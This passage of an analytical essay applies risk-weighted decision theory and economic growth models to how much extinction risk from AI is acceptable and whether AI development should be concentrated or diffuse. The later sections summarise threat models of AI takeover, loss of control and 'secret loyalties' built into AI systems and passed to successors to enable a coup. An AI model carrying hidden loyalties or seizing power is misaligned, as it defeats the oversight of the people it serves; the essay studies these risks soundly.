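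They doubt that this is coherent. A donor who hopes to give her life meaning by being benevolent can hardly succeed by acting against benevolence. The wish to be significant can also lead to ugly preferences. They imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon wanted above all to make a large difference, he would hope for the severe one.

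But this reply works only against donors who claim to be purely benevolent. A donor could admit that she cares about having helped particular people by the end of her life, as well as about the state of the world. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that such a wish is always wrong. But it is a poor basis for public policy, because a government or a committee like Daniel's has no life of its own to make meaningful.

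### Background uncertainty

Stochastic dominance is also a problem for people who are cautious about the world. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) considers a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The gamble has a higher expected value than doing nothing but a worse possible result, so neither option dominates and a cautious person may refuse it.

Now suppose that she cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is, apart from the effect of her choice. For any total T, the gamble lifts the world to T or above if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short of T by up to two lives. It drops the world below T if it fails and the rest of the world is at T or less than one life above it. Success and failure are equally likely, but the first case covers a range of totals twice as wide as the second. The first case is therefore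 more likely as long as the probability density never more than halves over a span of three lives. If this holds for every T, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total, so it stochastically dominates doing nothing. Everyone who follows REU then has to take it, however risk-avoidant they are.

The result requires three conditions. The background must be independent of the choice and its results, and its value must add to theirs. The background's value must also be widely spread, with probabilities that fall no faster than exponentially at the extremes. A bell curve falls too quickly to meet this last condition.

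For ordinary gambles, a modest spread in the background is enough to bring the threshold for dominance close to the threshold for positive expected value. Tarsney supposes that the agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value, and varies the chance of success while holding the chance of causing a death at 50%. The gamble has positive expected value if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives, the two thresholds are 0.025% and about 0.3%, so a cautious person has much more freedom to refuse a long shot.

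Tarsney also compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The gamble can't dominate if its probability is below roughly 1/w, where w is the width of the range that holds the middle half of the background probability. He thinks w is at least a billion lives, which would put the threshold at around one in a billion or lower. A large safety programme's chance of success might exceed that threshold, but Evie's chance of one in a trillion trillion would not, unless the background were vastly wider.

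Tarsney uses a story to defend the idea that Evie's duties could depend on how much happiness there is in distant galaxies, which may seem absurd. Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a magic box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, very often thousands, and that a negative total means years of misery. The safe choice no longer guarantees him 100 happy years. Whatever total he hopes for, the gamble now gives him a better chance of getting it, so he no longer has a reason to play safe.

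### Whether the result reaches extinction

The same test applies to Daniel's committee. Suppose catastrophe and a very good future are 100 points apart, and the background follows the exponential-tailed distribution that Tarsney uses in his lives-saved examples. Once the background's standard deviation reaches about 161 points, proceeding with the AI system dominates holding back, and no strictly increasing risk function could justify Daniel's vote against it.

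The result also removes most of the extra value that Buchak's argument gives to existential insurance. With r(p) = p², insurance was worth 1.91 and the lottery ticket 0.11. If we add a bell-shaped uncertainty with a standard deviation of 200 points to her three programmes and keep the same r, insurance is worth 1.14 and the lottery ticket 0.86.

If catastrophe means extinction, the committee's uncertainty probably doesn't meet the conditions. Most uncertainty about humanity's future matters only if humanity survives, so it isn't independent of the outcome. The background uncertainty would have to come from elsewhere. Tarsney looks to the rest of the universe, whose size has no known upper limit, and argues that giving even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution makes the overall distribution heavy-tailed.

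Even that uncertainty may not be fully independent, because if we don't know whether conscious life tends to go well, we are unsure about distant civilisations and our own future for the same reason. The universe may also be infinite, and Tarsney admits he has little to say about that possibility. A person who counts only what happens on Earth can probably keep a cautious attitude to extinction, but this will be much harder for someone who counts all value everywhere.

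This doesn't help either kind of person defend Evie. She subtracts what would have happened anyway, which removes the background from her calculation, so she can keep choosing nets even when the alternative gives a better chance of reaching any given level of total value.

### How the attitudes reorder causes

Rethink Priorities has tried to quantify these differences for a donor choosing between work on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. It models caution about the world by applying REU to eight states, defined by whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. It models caution about the difference the donor makes by applying a version of REU and a version of weighted-linear utility to the good or harm the donation does.

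The researchers modelled two kinds of project on existential risk. The risky kind does more good on average but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. For each kind, they considered benefits lasting either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years. The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm, and 0 means less than 10 units either way. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

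| | Expected value | REU, the world | REU, the world, with strong ambiguity aversion | REU, own difference | Weighted-linear, own difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, long benefits | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative project, long benefits | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| Risky project, short benefits | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative project, short benefits | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
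| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project with long benefits ranks first on expected value and on REU applied to the world, but last once the donor is moderately cautious about the difference she herself makes. Even mild caution can have this effect. Consider a donor who would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000, when an expected value maximiser would require 1%. Rethink Priorities estimates that she should fund none of the four existential-risk projects. With a power function, her k would be only about 1.3. Daniel, with k = 2, would require a 10% chance.

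Much also depends on what counts as making a difference. In the last two columns, a project gets credit only if it averts a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities ran another model in which lowering the probability of catastrophe also counts, and the donor is averse to ambiguity about how much she lowers it. In that model, the conservative project with long benefits keeps a score of 4 even under strong ambiguity aversion, while the risky one falls to −5. So a donor who wants to be fairly sure of making a difference can still fund some work on extinction risk, if she is satisfied with having made the world safer and picks projects that are unlikely to backfire.

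Caution about the world doesn't automatically favour extinction work in this model either. If the benefits last only 100 to 1,000 years, the cage-free campaigns score higher than both projects under REU, because a cautious donor wants to avoid bad states such as immense suffering among hens, which probably already exists. That result depends on assuming that hens are about 90% likely to be sentient and that, if they are, their capacity for welfare averages 0.29 of a human's.

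Rethink Priorities warns that many of the inputs are guesses. Its model leaves out diminishing returns to spending, indirect effects, and futures that contain great suffering. The possibility of such futures turned Pettigrew's donor against preventing extinction. The scores for existential risk also shift by two orders of magnitude depending on how long the benefits last, which is as large as many of the shifts caused by the donor's attitude to risk.

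## Economic models of how much AI risk to accept

The committee started from agreed scores for each future. Economists have tried to derive such scores from how much people consume and how long they live, then calculate the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for faster growth. In their models, risk aversion comes only from diminishing marginal utility, which is why Alice wanted exactly one bus fare. The models leave out the extra weight that Bob put on worse outcomes, but we can add it and see what changes.

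### Constant relative risk aversion

Most of these economists use one family of utility functions. If c is a person's consumption as a multiple of its present level, then

U(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or U(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

The constant ū determines how good life is compared with death, which has utility 0. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, determines how fast marginal utility falls. Each time consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three-quarters if γ is 2. The family is called constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) because a person's willingness to gamble a given percentage of her consumption doesn't depend on how rich she is.

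When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With γ = 2, for example, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. Each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. With γ = 1, every doubling adds the same 0.69, so utility has no upper limit.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets ū from what people pay to reduce risks to their lives. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so he takes a year of life to be worth six years of consumption. Life at present consumption then has a utility of 6, so ū is 6, 7 or 6.5 when γ is 1, 2 or 3, respectively.

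| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 times as much | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.495 |
| 100 times as much | 10.61 | 6.99 | just under 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

### Adding a risk function

Suppose, for illustration, that AI will either multiply everyone's consumption by ten or kill everyone. Let q be the probability of extinction. We can find the largest acceptable q in three steps:

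1. Find the utility of success. With log utility (γ = 1) it is 6 + ln 10 = 8.30, and with γ = 2 it is 7 − 1/10 = 6.90.
2. Set the value of building AI equal to 6, the value of not building it. An expected utility maximiser with log utility is indifferent when (1 − q) × 8.30 = 6, so 1 − q = 0.723 and q is about 28%. With γ = 2, 1 − q = 6 ÷ 6.90 = 0.870 and q is about 13%.
3. Apply the risk function r(p) = p² to the chance of survival. With log utility, (1 − q)² = 0.723, so 1 − q = 0.850 and q is about 15%. With γ = 2, (1 − q)² = 0.870, so 1 − q = 0.933 and q is about 7%.

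The next table adds γ = 3 and γ = 0, where every extra dollar is worth the same.

| | Largest acceptable risk, r(p) = p | Largest acceptable risk, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 60% | 37% |
| γ = 1 | 28% | 15% |
| γ = 2 | 13% | 7% |
| γ = 3 | 8% | 4% |

The two kinds of risk aversion compound because they affect different parts of the calculation. Diminishing marginal utility makes success worth less, while the risk function gives more weight to failure. The risk function p² roughly halves a threshold that is already low, because it weights an unlikely disaster at about twice its probability. The function 0.9p + 0.1p¹⁰⁰, which is steep only near certainty, lowers the 28% threshold to 20% but the 13% threshold to less than 4%.

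Someone with log utility and Daniel's risk function accepts a 15% risk of extinction, close to the 13% that someone with γ = 2 and no risk function accepts. Their answers would differ more if the potential gain from AI were larger. If AI could raise consumption without limit, the first person would accept any risk short of certain extinction, but the second would accept only about 14%.

### Jones's thresholds

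In Jones's simplest model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. At first, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so society should run the AI, because another year of growth is worth 0.1 years of consumption and the added risk is equivalent to losing only 0.06. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and society should stop running the AI when that value reaches ten years.

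With log utility, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss in the first year is already 0.12, so society should never start, even with log utility.

Daniel's risk function squares the chance of survival, which has the same effect as doubling the annual risk. A planner with log utility who would otherwise accept a one-in-three chance of extinction would therefore refuse to run the AI at all. With r(p) = p^1.5, which Pettigrew called moderate, she would run it for less than seven years and accept a total risk of about 6%.

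Jones also considers a single risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and in some versions the death rate halves. The last two columns show the results of applying Daniel's risk function to total welfare in the same model.

| γ | Faster growth | Faster growth, half the death rate | Faster growth, r(p) = p² | Faster growth, half the death rate, r(p) = p² |
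|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 19% | 35% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 0.9% | 14% |

For γ = 2, the threshold is 4.9%, below the 13% in our illustration, mainly because people would get richer even without AI. If consumption stayed constant without AI, the threshold would be about 12%. Even a "singularity" that immediately made consumption infinite would raise the threshold only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

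Longer lives matter much more because the ceiling on utility doesn't limit their value. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year for time preference after allowing for births, and by another 1% for deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. That gain alone would justify accepting a 25% risk, however little people valued extra consumption. He holds the birth rate fixed, so part of the gain comes from a larger population.

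### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower thresholds. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that explosive growth requires such AI to take over the main decisions, since slow human decision-makers would hold growth back. The takeover leads to catastrophe if the AI's goals are wrong from the start, or if they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. They score permanent human disempowerment as 0, the same as extinction.

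In their main case, growth is 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% without one, and the discount rate is 3%. They write θ for the parameter that Jones calls γ. The second column below gives the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction. The third gives the earliest acceptable date for extinction if it is certain but comes later.

| θ | Immediate risk | Delay before certain extinction | Immediate risk if a life-year is worth six years' consumption |
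|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | 20 years | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 8% |

The last column is a recalculation that keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life. This raises the threshold for θ = 1.5, their preferred value, from 0.28% to 16%. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence level at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level, as if someone living on $47,000 a year would still find life worth living on anything above $1 a year. With θ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure of $40,000 a year.

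Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on a value of life far above what people's spending on safety seems to imply. The weaker conclusion that risk thresholds are much lower when utility has a ceiling still holds at lower values of life. How the risk arrives also matters. If the annual risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, they find that a planner with θ = 1.5 should never build the AI.

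They also calculate that, if nobody could stop AI, a planner with log utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, this would put consumption only about seven years behind where it would have been.

### Waiting for safer AI

AI could also be built later, when it is safer, so the question becomes when to build it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies this question from the point of view of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

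Before considering delay, he compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that successful AI would raise this to 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

That figure depends on counting a year of life many centuries from now as much as a year today. With the same death rates and a 3% discount rate, the threshold falls to about 44%. Daniel's risk function lowers it further, to about 25%. Bostrom also considers diminishing marginal utility, but he applies it to years of life, with a γ of only 0.26. If we apply that to the undiscounted comparison, with 40 and 1,400 years as fixed spans, the longer life is worth about 14 times as much instead of 35 times, and the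 threshold is still 93%.

Even when the risk is below the threshold, it can be worth delaying AI to reduce it further. When Bostrom includes safety research in his model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. A long delay is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and it achieves too little if progress is very slow. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours developing it quickly and pausing briefly before release. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

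Daniel's risk function would justify longer waits than expected utility maximisation. Suppose the risk is now 20% and 2.5% of people die each year. If we count only the chance of living to see successful AI, an expected utility maximiser should wait a year if that would bring the risk below about 18%. A planner who applies r(p) = p² to total welfare should wait if it would bring the risk below about 19%. The planner gives extra weight to extinction but not to ordinary deaths, because those are a nearly certain loss of a small share of the population.

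Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead takes a limit on monthly risk as given and asks whether a regulator can enforce it without delaying AI too long. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed. Doing safety research first could lower this chance to 8% and reduce the value of AI services over five years by 13%, provided that the research is productive enough for the policy to work.

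Gan doesn't convert risk into the value of services, so he can't say whether 8% is low enough. If losing control is as bad as extinction and success multiplies consumption by ten, an 8% risk would be acceptable in our illustration with γ = 2 without the risk function, but not with it. Monthly limits can also allow more total risk than they seem to. A risk of 1% a month, the AI Futures Project's example, adds up to about 26% over the 30 months that Gan's scenario allows for development.

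### Future generations

Bostrom leaves out future generations, and he cautions in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors affect the best timing. Jones includes people not yet born but discounts their welfare.

Counting more people doesn't automatically lower the threshold. In Jones's simplest model, population size cancels out because everyone gains from growth and everyone loses from extinction. The threshold falls if future people have less to gain from building AI now, perhaps because they could build it later. Suppose future people add 94 units to the value of survival in our illustration, whether or not we build AI now. With log utility, success is then worth 102.3 and holding back is worth 100, so the threshold falls from 28% to 2.3%. With γ = 2, it falls from 13% to 0.9%. Adding r(p) = p² roughly halves both of these lower thresholds.

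Giving future generations more weight can raise the acceptable risk if AI permanently lowers the death rate, because many generations would enjoy the longer lives. When Jones reduces the discount rate in his singularity model, the risk threshold for γ = 2 rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves death rates, but falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if they stay the same.

Extinction risks from other causes also affect how much AI risk is acceptable, because they act like a higher discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it. In Jones's model of faster growth with γ = 2, an annual extinction risk of 1% from other causes would raise the acceptable risk from AI from 4.9% to 5.5%, because there is less future to lose. The effect is larger if AI would remove the other risk. Removing an annual risk of 0.1% would raise the acceptable risk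 from AI to 9.6%.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

All these models score the worst outcome at 0. Suppose that one AI failure in ten instead leads to a lasting future of misery with a utility of −60, ten times as bad as present life is good. The thresholds in our illustration then fall by between 40% and 50%:

| | Every failure is extinction | One failure in ten is worse |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, r(p) = p | 28% | 16% |
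| γ = 1, r(p) = p² | 15% | 8% |
| γ = 2, r(p) = p | 13% | 7% |
| γ = 2, r(p) = p² | 7% | 3.5% |

The thresholds would be higher if some failures left people with lives worth living. Some of the disempowerment that Growiec and Prettner score as 0 could be like this.

### One parameter for risk, time and inequality

In these models, γ describes both how people feel about gambles and how much they want to even out consumption over time. When a planner adds up people's utilities, it also describes how much she cares about inequality. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that attitudes to risk and time may differ, and suggest using preferences that separate them.

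Separating γ from the risk function could move the threshold either way. If economists estimate γ from choices between gambles, some of the caution they measure may come from the risk function. Adding r(p) = p² to γ = 2 would then count that caution twice, and the right threshold in our illustration might be nearer 15% than 7%. If they estimate γ from how people save, or from views about inequality, their estimate may include none of this caution, and adding the risk function is legitimate.

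The models also treat a certainty that 10% of people die as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the thresholds. REU can explain this view even if we ignore future generations. If the welfare of everyone alive totals 100, the certain loss of a tenth of them leaves 90, while Daniel values a 10% risk of losing everyone at 81. This explanation works only if he applies his risk function to total welfare. If he instead added up each person's REU, he would value the two equally.

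Inequality affects both who would accept the risk and how much good AI does. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the present average should accept a risk of up to 26% for a tenfold increase in her consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 6.5%. Both figures assume that everyone's consumption rises tenfold. If average consumption rises tenfold but a tenth of people receive the whole gain, the highest acceptable risk for γ = 2 falls from 13% to 1.6%, or 0.8% with Daniel's risk function. With log utility, it falls from 28% to 7%, or 3.6% with the risk function.

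A planner's threshold also matters only if someone can enforce it. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis, adds two rival teams to Jones's simplest model with log utility. In one case, the loser gets 30% less consumption than the winner, and the leader has only a small head start. To deter its rival, the leader then runs the AI for the equivalent of about 139 years instead of 40, and humanity's chance of survival falls from 67% to 25%.

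## Concentrated or diffuse AI development: which outcome is worst

Someone who has decided how much risk to accept from AI still has to decide who should build it. Supporters of concentrated development argue that it lowers the risk of extinction, because fewer people can misuse advanced AI and fewer rivals race to finish it first. Supporters of diffuse development argue that it lowers the risk of lasting tyranny, because no small group has AI that everyone else lacks. If both are right, each arrangement reduces one danger and increases the other, so a risk-avoidant person has to ask which is worse.

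### The case for few hands

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that if AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists spread widely, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. They propose a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences to build or distribute models, or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Deterrence only makes sense between rival powers, so they are arguing for a few actors to have powerful AI rather than just one.

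*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) instead treats loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) in the near term, and extinction as the probable result of losing control. It also lists misuse and war between great powers among the core risks. If superintelligence is that dangerous, even one project could destroy humanity by building it soon, so concentrating development helps mainly if the few developers are willing to wait.

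80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but grants that a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war, and if one actor held all the dangerous capabilities, terrorists could not use them. But the process of concentrating power might be more dangerous than the result, because powerful actors have more reason to make risky bets to avoid losing when the winner takes everything.

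These arguments mostly lack numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues refer in their abstract to raised odds of conflict and lowered barriers to catastrophe, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses words such as "default" and "likely".

### How a small group could seize power

Dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises a longer report on the subject, describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check:

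- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. Each generation of systems would help to design the next, so the loyalty could pass down until it reached the systems that run the army.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that surpasses human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

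Each of these is easier when development is concentrated. In the summary's fictional example, the American government merges all frontier AI work into one project under one director. The director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the army's robots surround the White House.

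In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought argues that power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup, because an elite with vast AI workforces could bypass the checks that now restrain it. 80,000 Hours describes one economic mechanism. Governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work harder and pay more tax. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, that reason would disappear.

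Extreme concentration of power is not inevitable. Progress may be too gradual for one developer to pull far ahead, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. People trying to seize power may also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. 80,000 Hours calls the probability of extreme concentration "high enough to be very concerning", a phrase that could mean 2% or 20%.

### The case for resilience

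The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation partly because they think it makes catastrophe more likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that many organisations already know how to build capable models and that training costs keep falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the number of developers small. Restriction also creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

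They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Someone who learns from AI how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), the two add that nonproliferation can provide a delay of at most a few months, because open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. They do not expect a smooth transition. Schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences against AI-assisted hacking, and restricting access to the best models might help them in the short run.

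Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that "the tension is inescapable", because publishing models openly could help society cope with ordinary misuse but could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still cautiously promote competition and open models, and would change course if AI developed differently from how they expect. This is reasonable if superintelligence is remote or would arrive with plenty of warning. Someone who expects it soon could accept everything they say about ordinary misuse and still want to restrict who can build it.

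They offer no probabilities because they think expected utility calculations about AI catastrophe are unviable. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a flush, but AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. If they are right, REU calculations are unviable too, since REU needs the same probabilities and utilities. The illustration below therefore only shows how the argument works and is not a basis for choosing a policy.

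### A choice between two dangers

Suppose that lasting tyranny has a utility of −100, extinction 0, mediocre survival 50 and flourishing 100. The probabilities come from no source:

| | Tyranny (−100) | Extinction (0) | Mediocre survival (50) | Flourishing (100) | EU | REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 6% | 4% | 40% | 50% | 64 | 41.4 |
| Diffuse | 1% | 10% | 53% | 36% | 61.5 | 44.1 |

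Ruth chooses concentrated development and Daniel chooses diffuse development. For him, the concentrated option is worth −100 + (0.94² × 100) + (0.90² × 50) + (0.50² × 50) = 41.36, and the diffuse option is worth −100 + (0.99² × 100) + (0.89² × 50) + (0.36² × 50) = 44.10.

We can compare the options one step at a time to see where they disagree:

| Step | Chance if concentrated | Chance if diffuse | Diffusion's lead in EU | Diffusion's lead in REU |
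|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding tyranny (adds 100) | 94% | 99% | +5.00 | +9.65 |
| Surviving without tyranny (adds 50) | 90% | 89% | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Flourishing (adds another 50) | 50% | 36% | −7.00 | −6.02 |
| Total | | | −2.50 | +2.73 |

Daniel gives almost twice as much weight as Ruth to the smaller risk of tyranny, and slightly less weight to the smaller chance of flourishing. Diffusion's higher risk of extinction hardly counts against it in the second row, because the two options have almost the same total risk of tyranny and extinction (10% and 11%), so the second step is about equally likely under both.

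Daniel's choice requires a fair amount of risk aversion. With Pettigrew's r(p) = p^1.5, concentration still leads by about 0.2. The ranking reverses when the exponent reaches about 1.54.

### Exchanging the dangers

Now suppose that extinction is the worst outcome, at −100, and tyranny is at 0. Suppose also that the options exchange probabilities, so that diffusion carries the larger risk of the worst outcome:

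| | Extinction (−100) | Tyranny (0) | Mediocre survival (50) | Flourishing (100) | EU | REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 1% | 10% | 53% | 36% | 61.5 | 44.1 |
| Diffuse | 6% | 4% | 40% | 50% | 64 | 41.4 |

Concentration still makes tyranny more likely and extinction less likely, as both sides assume. But Ruth now favours diffusion and Daniel favours concentration, although neither has changed their attitude to risk. Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't favour either option. It makes Daniel give extra weight to the worst outcome, but he has to judge separately which outcome that is and how likely it is under each option.

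Changing which outcome is worst can change his preference. If we keep the probabilities from the first example and swap only the utilities of tyranny and extinction, concentration is worth 45.2 to him and diffusion 27.1. Ruth also prefers concentration this time, by 66 to 52.5.

Small changes to the other numbers can matter as much. Each row below changes one thing in the first example. If a row changes the probability of a catastrophe, the probability of mediocre survival rises or falls to offset it.

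| Change | Ruth: concentrated, diffuse | Daniel: concentrated, diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64, 61.5 | 41.4, 44.1 |
| Concentration's tyranny risk is 5%, not 6% | 65.5, 61.5 | 44.2, 44.1 |
| Tyranny is −70, not −100 | 65.8, 61.8 | 44.9, 44.7 |
| Diffusion's extinction risk is 14%, not 10% | 64, 59.5 | 41.4, 40.6 |
| Diffusion's extinction risk is 4%, not 10% | 64, 64.5 | 41.4, 49.6 |

A single percentage point of tyranny risk is enough to move Daniel to concentration, and nobody can estimate that risk so precisely. The last row is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor believe, since they deny that restricting AI would make catastrophe less likely. If they are right, Ruth and Daniel both favour diffusion despite their different attitudes to risk. Much of the public argument is likewise about what concentration would do, which no decision theory can settle.

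### Is tyranny worse than extinction?

Extinction has a value of 0 in the first example because it leaves no future lives, good or bad. Lasting tyranny is worse than extinction only if the lives under it are, on the whole, worse than no lives at all. Pettigrew's miserable future, in which an oligarchy may have enslaved almost everyone, clearly meets this condition, but many tyrannies would not.

According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Most of them presumably have lives worth living, so a lack of political power isn't enough to make a future worse than extinction. Life under an AI-backed regime might be comfortable. Advanced AI could make people rich if the rulers allowed it, and rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. Such a world would be unjust, and it might make its rulers' moral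 blind spots permanent, but on our scale it would probably fall between extinction and mediocre survival.

Secure rulers may still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and people willing to seize absolute power are unlikely to be representative of humanity. Davidson (2025) gives this as one reason to fear human rulers more than AI ones in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note that Forethought describes as rough. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, while developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour. A human tyrant also seems more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful, and might make mistakes that a superhuman system would not.

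Davidson also gives reasons why AI takeover might be worse. If an AI system seized power, its training would have badly failed, and we know much less about the goals of such a system than about those of people. Future systems may also spend most of their training on tasks that reward productivity, not kindness. He leans only tentatively towards his conclusion. In the discussion of his note on the forum LessWrong, where it is titled *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalls that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation.

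Davidson compares two kinds of takeover, and an AI that took over might leave people alive, so he doesn't directly rank tyranny against extinction. But his point about sadism is relevant to that ranking, because deliberate cruelty is one of the few things that could give a whole future negative value.

The ranking also depends on how long each outcome lasts and whether people can recover from it. Extinction is permanent, whereas past tyrannies have ended. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why one built on AI might last. People whose labour and military service have no value can't win by striking or rebelling. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after he dies. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

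Suppose that some tyrannies in the first example end early enough to leave humanity with a future as good as mediocre survival. The average tyranny is better than extinction only if more than two-thirds of all tyrannies end this way. But Daniel switches to concentration once about one in five does, because the remaining risk of permanent tyranny is then too small to outweigh the better chance of flourishing.

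If life under a tyranny is worth living, every extra generation makes extinction worse by comparison, because extinction would prevent those lives. If it is not, every extra generation makes the tyranny worse. Counting future people therefore widens the gap between the two outcomes but does not determine which is worse. Someone who gives no weight to creating new lives would compare only the effects on people alive today. Extinction would cut their lives short, and most of them might well prefer an unfree life to an early death.

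### A smaller catastrophe in place of a larger one

If tyranny is bad but much less bad than the alternative, it might seem that we should welcome it as protection. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* makes this argument about human takeover and AI takeover. If a human takeover loses 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover loses nearly all of it, and a human takeover would prevent an AI one, then a higher chance of human takeover is an improvement whenever the probability of AI takeover is above 10%.

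To account for Daniel's attitude to risk, suppose a future with no takeover is worth 100, a human takeover 90 and an AI takeover 0. Daniel would accept a certain human takeover in place of the whole gamble once the risk of AI takeover passed about 5%, since 0.949² × 100 is about 90. Ruth would accept it only once the risk passed 10%.

But for a small rise in the chance of human takeover, Daniel's threshold is also 10%. The rise takes probability from AI takeover and from no takeover in proportion to how likely each is. Both changes happen at almost the same point on his risk function, where it has one slope, so he gives the gain and the loss the same extra weight, which cancels out. The same holds for any smooth, strictly increasing risk function. Caution therefore makes a lesser evil more attractive when it is guaranteed, but not when it only becomes slightly more likely.

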